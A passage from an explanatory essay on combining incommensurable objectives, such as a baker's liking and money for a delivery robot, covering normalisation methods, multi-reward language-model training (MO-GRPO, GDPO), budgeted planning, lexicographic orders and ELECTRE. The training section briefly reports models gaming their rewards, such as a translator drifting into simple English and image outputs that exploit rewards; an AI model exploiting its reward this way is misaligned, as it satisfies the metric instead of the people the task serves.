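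Wilde and colleagues add a small multiple of the plain sum to break ties. Without this term, a round that scored 6 and earned 60 euros would tie with B at equal weights even though it dominates B, because both have the same worst shortfall.

The weighted maximum can be harder to compute than the weighted sum. When a robot plans on a graph and each path's cost is the sum of its edge costs, standard shortest-path methods can minimise a weighted sum by extending the best shorter paths. With a weighted maximum, the objective that determines the maximum may change as the path gets longer, so the best path may not contain the best shorter paths. Wilde and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They offer an exact search and a faster version that may miss the best path.

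Whether the robot should select H depends on the baker. The neighbours might complain about a round that scores 2 but not about one that scores 3. If the step from 2 to 3 is worth more than 12 euros and the next three points together are worth less than 3 euros, H is better than both B and C. A curved additive value function would also select it. But if the robot runs every morning and the baker cares only about averages, H is a poor choice, because three mornings of C and one of B also average 3 points and bring in 66.25 euros a day.

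### Barzilai and Wolfert on valid aggregation

Some theorists argue that one form of normalisation is the only valid way to combine preferences. They start from a stricter test than the one Stevens proposed, the *Principle of Reflection* in Barzilai's *Preference Function Modelling* (2010). Under this principle, a mathematical operation on scale values is legitimate only if it corresponds to an operation on the things measured. If we can only tell which of two sticks is longer, we can number them in order of length, but adding those numbers is a mistake because nothing we can do with the sticks corresponds to the addition.

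Ordinary mathematics applies to time and potential energy, even though their scales have no natural zero. Barzilai denies that it automatically applies to every scale whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. Someone must first identify the operation on preferences that addition reflects. Barzilai argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries don't provide one, so utility theory doesn't justify adding utilities. This view is much more radical than Smith and Dyer's, which is that addition is justified if the user's preferences satisfy certain conditions.

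Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, turns Barzilai's theory into a procedure for engineers. It rests on four axioms:

- *Preference preservation*: preference scores lie on an interval scale, so only differences between them carry meaning.
- *Comparable criteria*: an analyst may combine preferences on different criteria only if equal differences mean the same on all of them.
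- *Meaningful zero-reference*: all criteria share a stable reference point, from which the analyst measures differences.
- *Uniqueness*: equivalent information about preferences cannot lead to conflicting rankings.

Wolfert's procedure converts the scores on each criterion into z-scores and takes their weighted average, the *weighted centroid*:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ

According to Wolfert, this is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The main example has four designs, each with preference scores from 0 to 100 for functionality, footprint and cost. These criteria have weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. A second set of scores uses the same weights.

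| Design | First scores | Weighted mean | Centroid | Second scores | Weighted mean | Centroid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100, 0, 90 | 85 | **0.69** | 80, 0, 24 | 44 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0, 100, 100 | 60 | 0.15 | 0, 100, 68 | 44 | **0.19** |
| 3 | 20, 45, 55 | 40 | −0.39 | 30, 45, 55 | 44 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 85, 60, 0 | 40 | −0.44 | 95, 60, 0 | 44 | −0.21 |

In the second set, the plain weighted mean gives all four designs the same score, whereas the centroid ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4. The centroid breaks the tie only because the z-scores change the effective weights, though Wolfert counts the result in its favour. The cost scores have the smallest standard deviation, about 27, compared with 38 for functionality. Dividing by the standard deviations makes a point of cost count 1.8 times as much as a point of functionality, instead of 1.25 times. The tie was correct if the points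 were already comparable, and if they weren't, we can't tell from the spread of the designs' scores how a point of cost compares with a point of functionality.

Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, applies the theory to the rival methods. Converting safety, time and emissions into euros makes them commensurable for accounting, but a euro's worth of safety need not matter as much to someone as a euro's worth of clean air. The gap between 10 and 11 million euros may also matter more than the gap between 100 and 101 million. Replacing euros with points from 0 to 100 doesn't fix this, because a tenth of one range can matter far more to the user than a tenth of another.

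This is a good objection to a rate that a designer guesses or takes from market prices, but a weaker one to a rate that the baker states, because "three points are worth 20 euros to me" is a statement of the baker's preferences. The curves in the additive value model can also allow for the first 10 euros mattering more than the last 10. Wolfert instead proposes having every affected person rate all the consequences, including the money, and excluding any option that someone finds unacceptable before computing the centroid. Asking the baker to rate the returns as well seems sensible, but the two sets of ratings would still need a common unit.

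### Whether the standard deviation is a common unit

Wolfert answers that the z-scores provide the unit, but the objection to 0-to-100 scores applies to z-scores too. If sharing a range doesn't make a tenth of that range equally important on every criterion, then sharing a standard deviation of 1 doesn't make one standard deviation equally important either.

Range normalisation casts doubt on the uniqueness claim because it is also unaffected by any change of zero and unit. In one of Wolfert's test cases, three options score (0, 0), (0, 100) and (100, 60), with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Range normalisation ranks the third option first, with 0.72 against 0.70 for the second, while the centroid ranks the second option first. Wolfert concludes that range normalisation violates the axioms because it lacks a common zero, but moving the zero of a scale never changes the order of the totals. The rankings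 differ only because the two methods use different units, and invariance doesn't determine which unit to use.

With only two options, z-scores discard the size of the gap between them, because one option gets +1 and the other −1 on every criterion where they differ. Wolfert describes an analyst choosing between job A, which scores 15 for growth and pays 50,000 euros, and job B, which scores 20 and pays 45,000. Growth has a weight of 0.6 and salary 0.4. The plain weighted sum favours A or B depending on the unit of salary, while the z-scores favour B in any unit, by 0.2 to −0.2. But they would give the same result if job B paid 5,000 euros. For the baker, any two rounds where neither dominates the other would tie at equal weights, whether the difference in return was one euro or a thousand.

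Small differences can also become too important when there are more options. Wolfert gives another example with four designs, where quality has a weight of 0.5 and safety and reliability 0.25 each. Design 1 scores 0.87, 0.62 and 0.53, and design 4 scores 0.79, 0.93 and 0.56. The weighted mean puts design 4 first, but the centroid puts design 1 first, even though it is the worst of the four on both safety and reliability. The designs hardly differ in quality, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the differences. That would be right if people cared a great deal about a few hundredths of quality, but the analyst would have to ask them whether they do.

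Barzilai's own principle supports the same conclusion. For the baker, adding z-scores would have to reflect some operation on preferences that makes 2.5 points of liking equal to 18.5 euros. The addition corresponds to nothing unless the baker has said that these amounts are equal, in which case the z-scores only repeat that exchange rate. Using z-scores therefore stipulates a common unit. This may still be reasonable when a robot has to act and has nothing better to go on, but it needs a different kind of argument.

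Wolfert also rejects distances to an ideal point because different distance measures give different rankings. For options scoring (90, 10), (50, 50) and (10, 90), the centroid gives a three-way tie, whereas the Euclidean distance ranks (50, 50) first. Someone who dislikes lopsided outcomes would also rank it first, and no weighted sum, including the centroid, can represent that preference. Wolfert's tests put the ideal point one standard deviation above the mean on every criterion, so options are penalised for exceeding it. The ideal point is usually set at the best available values, which no option can exceed.

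### Equal say between moral theories

The most careful argument for such a stipulation comes from moral philosophy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and has no common unit for the theories' ratings. They suggest in a footnote that their approach might also help combine incommensurable goods, such as economic development and the environment.

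They judge a normalisation by a principle of *equal say*, which requires that theories in which a person has equal confidence have equal influence over that person's decisions. They reject range normalisation on this ground. Their example is Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism that can't count anything as worse than ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the worst options of both theories equally bad, so the lie is as wrong on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. It therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

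The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one end of its range or the other, while the utilitarian theory puts most options near the middle. *Variance normalisation* corrects for this by giving every theory the same variance, which amounts to using z-scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues derive variance normalisation from plausible axioms under two formal definitions of equal say, but range normalisation under only one of those definitions. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best choice.

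The difference can matter to the baker too. Suppose the robot has hundreds of possible rounds, half scoring 2 and half 9, so the standard deviation is 3.5 points. The returns still run from 20 to 70 euros, but nearly all are close to 45, with a standard deviation of 5 euros. A point is still worth 7.14 euros under range normalisation, but it is now worth 1.43 euros under z-scores. Among A, B and C, the best choice is B at 7.14 euros a point and C at 1.43.

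The designer must choose which options to measure the spread over. A *narrow* method uses only the options in the present choice, while a *broad* one uses every option the person might ever face, weighted by how likely it was at the outset. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version, partly because every narrow method can rank A above B, B above C and C above A in separate choices. Adding or removing an option can also reverse a ranking within one choice. Their more important reason is that narrow methods can't reflect that some choices matter more to one theory than to another. If one morning's rounds all score between 7 and 7.5, narrow range normalisation treats that half point as equal to the full 50 euros. A point is then worth 100 euros, fourteen times as much as before.

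So a designer who wants to set the rate from data should calculate it from a long record of possible rounds and then keep it fixed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the broad version is harder to apply, because we rarely know how all possible options are distributed. For an agent that acts over time, the designer must also choose which quantity's variance to measure. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* divides each theory's estimates of the long-run value of actions by a standard deviation based on the estimates' expected variance across time steps.

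Equal influence is easier to defend for theories than for liking and money. A person who is equally unsure of two theories has a reason not to let either dominate, but the baker might care more about money, in which case equal influence misrepresents the baker. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish discovering how two theories really compare from putting incomparable theories on a common scale. Only the second aim fits a robot with no exchange rate between liking and money, so equal weights are a default that the baker should be able to override.

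One of their collaborators was less optimistic about finding a principled method, and wrote in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had failed "in a certain sense". The collaborator also noted that any normalisation is vulnerable to lying if it always selects undominated options and doesn't let one party dictate the result. This is less of a worry with a single baker than with several people who each submit scores.

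### Several rewards in language-model training

Engineers who train language models face a similar problem on a large scale, and they can test their solutions. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each gets a reward. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

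The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them up and normalise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed that the reward with the largest variance then dominates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO instead normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so both correlations become 0.71 and changing a reward's unit or zero point has no effect.

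A test of MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation used one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability of a Llama model's output from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In some cases the model produced simple English instead of Japanese. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

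Penalising outputs in the wrong language removed most of the difference between GRPO and MO-GRPO in translation into Chinese. Without the penalty, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added it, these figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's approval was 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In another test, where a quality reward favoured long answers and a second reward favoured answers of a set length, MO-GRPO barely changed a Llama model, whose quality went from 5.26 to 5.28. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but it means the training accomplished very little.

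They also tried fixing the mean and standard deviation of each reward at values measured once on older data. This worked almost as well as normalising within every group, and they infer that what matters is a reasonable scale. That supports the broad version of normalisation, although they warn that a fixed scale can make training unstable when new data has different statistics.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrived at nearly the same method because GRPO can fail to give a model extra credit for meeting two goals instead of one. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns a single reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer earns both rewards. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the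 second answer earns both. GDPO then normalises the totals again over the whole training batch to keep their size stable.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks. When they trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. On competition maths problems, they rewarded a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. After training with GRPO, the model solved 50.2% of the AIME problems, and 2.1% of its answers were too long. With GDPO, it solved 53.1%, and 0.2% were too long. The untrained model had solved 55.4%, but 85.6% of its answers were too long. Both methods therefore shortened the answers at some loss of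 accuracy, and normalisation doesn't determine whether the shorter answers were worth that loss.

Weights didn't control the trade-off reliably either. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that the model tends to optimise whichever reward is easier to obtain, almost regardless of the weights. So giving a normalised reward a weight of one half doesn't set an exchange rate of one half in the trained model's behaviour.

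*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that z-scores are also fragile when rewards are binary, tied or skewed. For example, if one answer in eight earns a pass-or-fail reward, its z-score is 2.65, but if half the answers earn it, each passing answer gets 1. The paper replaces z-scores with a bounded scale that compresses extreme gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that keeps only the order of the rewards, on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the size of their scores may mean nothing.

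Separate normalisation has had mixed results. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a small Qwen model reached 73.0% on a set of school maths problems, better than when the rewards were summed first. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts to use GDPO or variants of it, and none beat the existing baseline, partly because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. The report attributes the results of two others to normalising every reward separately, which diluted the signal for correct answers, and it recommends giving the secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

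Liu and colleagues had tested a rule of this kind by giving the length reward only to correct answers. GDPO's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weight on length also had a steadier effect than before. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise normalises three rewards separately for a model that generates images, but adds gates that depend on the prompt and a veto against outputs that exploit the rewards.

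## Putting one scale first or setting a limit on it

When Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct, they put one goal ahead of the other instead of weighing the two. The baker could treat liking and money in a similar way. The robot could run the round the baker likes best among those that earn enough, or it could rank the rounds by score and use money only to break ties. Neither rule needs an exchange rate between points and euros, because the two are never added together.

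Suppose the baker wants the highest score subject to a minimum net return.

| Minimum net return | Rounds that qualify | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | A, B, C, D | A |
| 50 | B, C | B |
| 60 | C | C |

The units don't affect the choice. If the robot counts in cents, the minimum changes from 50 to 5,000 and the same rounds qualify. Only the order of the scores matters, so the baker can score out of 1,000 or square every score, and a minimum of 50 euros still selects B. This method suits a baker who can rank the rounds but whose scores mean little beyond their order.

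The limit can also go on the score. Among rounds that score at least 5, B has the highest net return, at 55 euros. The baker then only has to decide which rounds are acceptable.

### Whether a limit is an exchange rate in disguise

With a minimum of 50 euros, the robot runs B, which it would also do at any exchange rate between 3.75 and 11.67 euros per point. Someone who favours exchange rates will object that the baker has still set a rate, without considering what it is. Economists call the rate that a limit implies its *shadow price*, which is how much the best achievable result improves when the limit loosens by one unit.

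The objection is right if the robot can mix rounds and the limit applies to the average. Suppose the baker needs an average of 60 euros a day. The best plan is to run C on a third of the mornings and B on the rest, which gives an average score of 4.67. To earn one more euro a day, the robot would have to replace B with C on another fifteenth of the mornings, which would lower the average score by 4/15 of a point. The shadow price is therefore about 0.27 points per euro, or 3.75 euros per point, for any required average between 55 and 70 euros. At exactly that rate B and C have equal totals, so adding alone does not determine how often to run each.

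If the robot must choose a single round, there may be no implied rate. Round H, which scores 3 and earns 58 euros, does not have the highest weighted sum under any weights. But if the round must earn at least 57 euros, only H and C qualify, and the robot runs H because it has the higher score.

A limit is often a fact about the world. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) gives the example of a planetary rover with a drone whose battery holds 20 units of charge. A photograph of one site is worth 10 and a photograph of another is worth 15, but taking both uses 24 units. In the best feasible plan, the drone photographs only the second site and uses 18 units. Nobody has to decide how much charge a photograph is worth. With a battery that held 24 units, the drone would take both photographs, although their values would be the same.

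A fixed budget can also produce an exchange rate between two scales, so the rate need not be set in advance. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for distributing humanitarian aid, maximises estimated welfare across households within a fixed budget. Its planner repeatedly picks the aid package with the highest welfare per dollar, if the remaining money covers it. The welfare per dollar of the last package bought is roughly the exchange rate at that budget, and it would normally fall if donors gave more. The reliability of this rate depends on the welfare measure. *AllotNet* values closing the same relative gap equally for a household of eight and a household of two, but it does not count costs per household in this way.

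The objection is stronger when the baker picks a limit because it sounds reasonable. Suppose a new round scores 9 and earns 49 euros. A minimum of 50 excludes it, so the robot runs B and gives up three points for 6 more euros, as if a point were worth at most 2 euros. But it also chooses B over C, which implies that a point is worth at least 3.75 euros. If the baker must repay 50 euros of a loan every day, both choices make sense, because 49 euros wouldn't cover the payment. If 50 is just a round number, the baker would probably want to make an exception, and a stated rate of euros per point would describe the baker's preferences better.

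An agent can keep to even a real budget only as well as it can predict its spending. *Opti-Q* (2026) plans how to put questions to several language models within limits on money and time, and it checks each plan's estimated cost before running it. Depending on the budget, 1.5 to 5.0% of plans overran on money alone, up to 3.3% on time alone, and 0.6 to 4.7% on both. The plans that kept to their budgets used about a third of the money and slightly over a quarter of the time allowed. With that much left over, a slightly larger budget would usually change nothing, so the shadow price would be zero.

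### Oversubscription planning

Planning researchers turned to budgets because of space missions. Smith (2004) pointed out in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* that NASA often has more goals than time and resources allow, for example when scheduling the Hubble telescope or choosing experiments for a Mars rover. Planning programs at the time took a fixed list of goals and reported failure unless they could achieve all of them. In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith adds that planning for such missions begins before anyone has fully defined the goals and preferences. At that stage the team may know the battery's capacity but not how much charge an experiment is worth.

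Domshlak and Mirkis define an oversubscription planning task as

Π = ⟨V, s₀, u; O, c, b⟩

where V is a set of variables that describe the state, s₀ is the initial state, u gives the value of each state, O is the set of actions, c gives their costs, and b is the budget. The quality of a plan π that ends in state s is

Q(π) = u(s) if c(π) ≤ b, and −∞ otherwise

Net-benefit planning, which assumes a common unit, instead uses u(s) − c(π), the value of the end state minus the cost of the plan. Domshlak and Mirkis place the two among four kinds of planning, which differ in whether cost and value are each treated as a preference or a constraint.

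| | Lower cost is better | Cost must stay within a budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher value is better | Net-benefit planning | Oversubscription planning |
| The plan must reach a goal | Classical planning | Cost-bounded planning |

Oversubscription planning takes more steps than the other three, which a planner can solve by finding a single lowest-cost path through the possible states. With a budget and many valuable states, the planner has to find the lowest-cost path to each valuable state, discard the states whose paths exceed the budget, and pick the most valuable of the rest.

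*In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis, 2016) shows that finding the best plan within a budget is hard even in very simple cases. Suppose the delivery robot has three optional stops that don't affect one another. If value and cost share a unit, it can consider each stop separately and make those worth more than they cost. With a budget, making one stop may leave too little battery for another. If the stops are worth 10, 7 and 7 points and use 6, 5 and 5% of the battery, and the robot has 10% to spare, the best choice is the two smaller stops, for 14 points. A robot that started with the stop worth the most points per unit of charge would choose the 10-point stop and not have enough left for either of the others.

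No exchange rate gives the right answer here either. To exclude the first stop, 1% of charge must be worth more than 1.67 points, but to include the other two, it must be worth less than 1.4. Choosing the best set of stops within a budget is the *knapsack problem*, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. It is manageable when the budget is a small whole number, because a program can work out the best choice for every budget up to that number.

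### Searching within a budget

The algorithm that Domshlak and Mirkis use is *best-first branch-and-bound* search. It keeps a list of partial plans, each with its cost so far and an optimistic estimate of the highest value it could still reach with the remaining budget. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the partial plan with the highest estimate, and stop if that estimate is no higher than the value of the best plan found so far.
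2. Record this plan as the best so far if the state it has reached is more valuable than any earlier one.
3. Extend it by every possible action.
4. Discard any extension that exceeds the budget or whose estimate is no higher than the best value so far.

If the estimates are never too low, the resulting plan is optimal. In the truck example, where every action costs 1 and the budget is 4, a plan that loads both packages has used 3 units before the truck leaves. The last unit gets the truck to its destination but leaves nothing for unloading, so a good estimate for this plan is 0. Once the planner has found the plan that delivers one package, it can discard the plan that loads both.

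A planner can safely discard a partial plan once it exceeds the budget, because adding actions never lowers the total cost. To enforce a minimum on the baker's net return, the planner would also need an upper estimate of the fees still to come, since a robot with a net loss of 5 euros halfway through its round may still earn 60 euros.

*A∗ Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning* (Katz and Keyder, 2022) adapts Keyder and Geffner's translation for soft goals. Missed value becomes a cost, but the planner counts it separately from the cost of actions. Because the planner minimises missed value while keeping action costs within the budget, it can use A∗, the standard search algorithm for finding lowest-cost paths. How much of the search it can discard depends on the quality of its estimates.

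Ordinary estimates for A∗ ignore the budget, so they are nearly useless here. In Katz and Keyder's example, an agent can visit two places in a row, each worth 10. Reaching the first costs 1, and going on to the second costs 1 more. If an estimate ignores the budget, it predicts that the agent will miss nothing, but the agent must miss 10 with a budget of 1 and 20 with a budget of 0. Katz and Keyder's *bound-sensitive* estimates take the remaining budget into account.

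When the budget was 25% of the best known cost of achieving every goal, simple branch-and-bound without informative estimates solved 1,190 competition problems, and A∗ with the better of the two new estimates solved 1,178. When the budget was 100% of that cost, they solved 651 and 701 respectively. Good estimates help when the budget allows more than the planner can explore.

Speck describes a different approach, developed with Katz, that handles whole sets of states at once in compressed form and needs no estimates. It solved 3,929 of 6,668 tasks across the four budget levels, while the best other method tested solved 3,524.

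*Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) covers the case of an operator who must cut an approved plan to fit a new budget and may only delete actions, not reorder them or add new ones. In space operations, for instance, skipping a command can be safer than uploading an unchecked sequence.

The actions depend on one another, so the operator can't simply keep those with the most value per unit of cost. In one example, the first action costs 10 and achieves a goal worth 1, while the second costs 5 and achieves a goal worth 2 but is possible only after the first. With a budget of 10, the operator can keep only the first action, even though it has less value per unit of cost.

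Del Toro and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, but their best method solved all 266 test problems at budgets of 25, 50 and 75% of the original plan's cost. Some of the original plans had more than 1,000 actions. The method represents the problem as linear constraints on yes-or-no variables. When the goals had different values, an oversubscription planner solved 169, 156 and 154 of the problems at those budgets.

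### Advice in order of priority

A user may find it easier to mark what is good or bad than to score whole trajectories. Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2019), in *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising*, let an operator draw advice on a robot's map. They had disaster sites and chemical plants in mind, where designers can't foresee every puddle or patch of broken glass. The resulting model, an *Advice-MDP*, replaces the reward function of a Markov decision process with five kinds of advice:

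- *Goal states* are places the robot should reach.
- *Forbidden states* are dangerous places it should enter only if it has no other way to reach a goal.
- *Desired states* are places such as safe, firm ground.
- *Undesired states* are slow or inconvenient places, such as sand.
- *Forbidden actions* are actions it must not take in certain states, such as switching on a visible sensor.

The algorithm first deletes the forbidden actions from the model, so no policy can include them. It then looks for the best balance between reaching goals and avoiding forbidden states. It balances desired against undesired states only when actions are equally good in this respect.

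To compare actions, the algorithm keeps a separate count of expected visits for each kind of state, with a minus sign for the kinds to avoid. The list (2, 0, 5, −7) means that the robot can expect to reach two goals, no forbidden states, five desired states and seven undesired ones. For each action a and each kind of state c, it then calculates a *regret*:

regret(a, c) = |V(a, c) − V*(c)| / |ideal(c) − anti-ideal(c)|

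V(a, c) is the count if the robot takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V*(c) is the count it could achieve if it optimized for c alone. The ideal and anti-ideal are the highest and lowest values of V(a, c) among the available actions. If they are equal, the choice of action doesn't affect c and the regret is 0. The algorithm adds the regrets for goals and forbidden states and picks the action with the lowest sum. It breaks ties using the sum of the regrets for desired and undesired states.

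So each level of the order still uses normalisation and addition, and still has their problems. Suppose the robot can either reach the goal through forbidden ground or stay safe and never reach it. If the first action is the best possible for reaching goals and the second is the best possible for avoiding forbidden states, the first has a regret of 0 for goals and 1 for forbidden states, and the second has 1 and 0. The sums are equal whether the route crosses one forbidden tile or ten. The choice then depends on the desired and undesired states, even though the robot is supposed to cross forbidden ground when it has no other way to the goal.

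Vanhée and colleagues say their algorithm always found optimal policies in experiments where the robot could avoid bad ground. Where it couldn't, they call the routes "very satisfactory" but don't measure how far these routes were from optimal.

The scheme avoids a single reward because a weighted sum can accept three undesired places in exchange for one desired place, and because losing three wheels is much worse than losing one. Its separate counts are also easier for an operator to understand than a reward function. But it leaves out the baker's euros, since the advice replaces the reward. The baker would have to add net return as another criterion and choose its level. Net return would need a rate or a normalisation if it shared a level with the goals, and would only break ties if it had its own level at the bottom.

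In the application, operators of mobile robots for missions such as scouting risky areas used a wrist-worn tablet to mark areas of the map green, orange or red. The robot turned the map into a grid of 400 by 400 tiles, and the software proposed a route within two seconds. In one test, the robot had to get past a virtual hole in the floor. It fell in without advice, but with advice it got past in 43.4 seconds and needed 8.1 seconds of the operator's time. Driving by remote control took 27.2 seconds and occupied the operator throughout. When the operator could only accept or reject proposed routes, the robot took 75.2 seconds and the operator spent 34.9 seconds.

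These results support the claim that drawing advice saves the operator time, but the evidence is limited. The paper tests only two scenarios, reports 20 repetitions in the text but 12 in the table, and gives averages without a measure of spread. In the other scenario, an ordinary corridor, the operator gave no advice. The paper doesn't compare the order of priority with a weighted sum in either scenario.

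### Strict order and slack

A strict lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first. If the score comes first, the robot runs A, and it would still run A if B earned 5,500 euros instead of 55. The net return can change the choice only if another round also scores exactly 9. If the net return comes first, the robot runs C because it has the highest return, so the robot doesn't run B under either order.

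Money matters only when rounds tie for the baker's top score, so its influence depends on the convention for rounding scores. If hundreds of rounds get whole-number scores out of 10, many will tie for first place, and the robot will choose whichever of those earns most. If a program calculates the scores to three decimal places, there will be almost no ties, and money will hardly ever affect the choice.

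Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a strict order too rigid because it rules out a large saving even when the added risk is minimal. They add *slack*, an amount δ of the first objective that the agent may give up to do better on the second. If the score comes first with a slack of three points, the robot keeps A and B as options and runs B because B earns more. With a slack of two it runs A, and with a slack of seven it runs C.

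The baker states the slack in points, so it needs no exchange rate. However, it requires differences between scores to be meaningful, while a minimum such as "at least as good as B" does not. The rounds it allows also depend on the highest-scoring round available. If a new round scored 10 and earned nothing, a slack of three would exclude B, and the robot would run A.

For an agent that acts over many steps, small losses add up. Let γ be the factor by which each later reward counts for less. If every action may lose up to η of the first objective, the total loss is at most

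η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total loss within δ. If γ is 0.9, a total slack of 10 seconds lets each action lose up to one second. Their algorithm finds the best values for the first objective, keeps only the actions within η of the best in each state, and maximises the second objective over those actions. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the agent may use much less slack than the user allowed.

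The order can also depend on the state. Wray and colleagues plan routes for a car that can drive itself only on larger roads. While the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, avoiding fatigue comes first. On a map of Boston, the resulting policy takes a direct route when the driver is alert and a longer route, driven mostly by the car, when the driver is tired.

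They also prove that fixed weights cannot reproduce some of these policies. In their example, two states require a weight of exactly one third on the first objective, and two others require exactly two thirds. The proof relies on the order of the objectives changing between states, so it leaves open whether weights that also change between states would work. The algorithm takes modestly longer than a weighted sum. On their New York map, the largest they tried, it took 16,219 seconds, compared with 14,522 for the weighted sum, and a version for graphics processors took 526.

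### When preferences need two numbers

Without the continuity axiom, utilities become lists of numbers, but Hausner's theorem doesn't establish how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case where exactly two numbers are needed. In this case, preferences among safe lotteries, those with no chance of one particular outcome, satisfy all the usual axioms, but any lottery with some chance of that outcome is worse than every safe one.

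Suppose hitting a pedestrian is such an outcome for the baker, who otherwise prefers B to C. Any risk of an accident then makes B worse than C. No probability of an accident makes the two equally good, so continuity fails and no single number can represent the baker's preferences.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a pair of numbers can represent a preference that puts avoiding an accident first. The accident has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome o has utility (0, u(o)). The agent first compares the probability of avoiding an accident, and compares the expected utility of what happens otherwise only if those probabilities are equal. At 5 euros per point, B is worth 85 and C is worth 80. If B carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident and C carries none, B's pair is (−0.001, 84.9) and C's is (0, 80), so the agent chooses C.

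The two numbers also interact over time. For an ordinary step e followed by a sequence τ, the utilities are

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)

where r(e) is the reward for the step and γ(e) is a positive multiplier. The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. If the robot earns a 20-euro fee and then has a 10% chance of an accident, the fee adds only 18 to the second number. A designer who kept two ordinary running totals, one for safety and one for money, would miss this.

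Shakerinava and colleagues compare a strict order, a penalty for risk and a limit on risk in a case where the agent's path can cut through an unsafe area. The strict order gives a longer path that avoids the area, the penalty gives a shorter path through it, and the limit can give either, depending on where the designer sets it. With limits on expected values, the best policy may also have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts, which can make plans inconsistent over time. With a strict order, under mild assumptions, one policy without randomness is best from every starting state.

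Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. The baker's liking for a round doesn't seem to be one, since few people would turn down every sum of money to keep a hundredth of a point. Avoiding accidents is a better candidate, but the problem with ties returns. If B has an accident risk of one in 10,000 and D one in 10,001, the robot must run D, even though B has a higher score and a higher net return. Real risks are almost never exactly equal, so the baker would need some slack here too, for example by treating every round with a risk below one in a million as equally safe. The robot would still need a way to choose among those rounds.

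## Comparing without a single score

Exchange rates and normalisation both give every round a total. Some decision analysts prefer not to calculate one when the scales share no unit. They compare the rounds two at a time, scale by scale, and accept that some pairs may have no winner. Others remove the dominated rounds and let the user choose among the rest.

### ELECTRE

In the mid-1960s, a team at the consultancy SEMA was studying how firms should choose new activities and ran into trouble with weighted sums. Bernard Roy joined them as a consultant, and together they developed ELECTRE, the first of the *outranking* methods. An option a outranks b if there is enough support for the claim that a is at least as good as b, and no strong objection to it. *Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization* (2021) describes the two tests:

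- *Concordance* measures the support. In the simplest version, it is the total weight of the criteria on which a is at least as good as b, with all the weights adding up to 1. It has to reach a threshold, which is usually at least one half.
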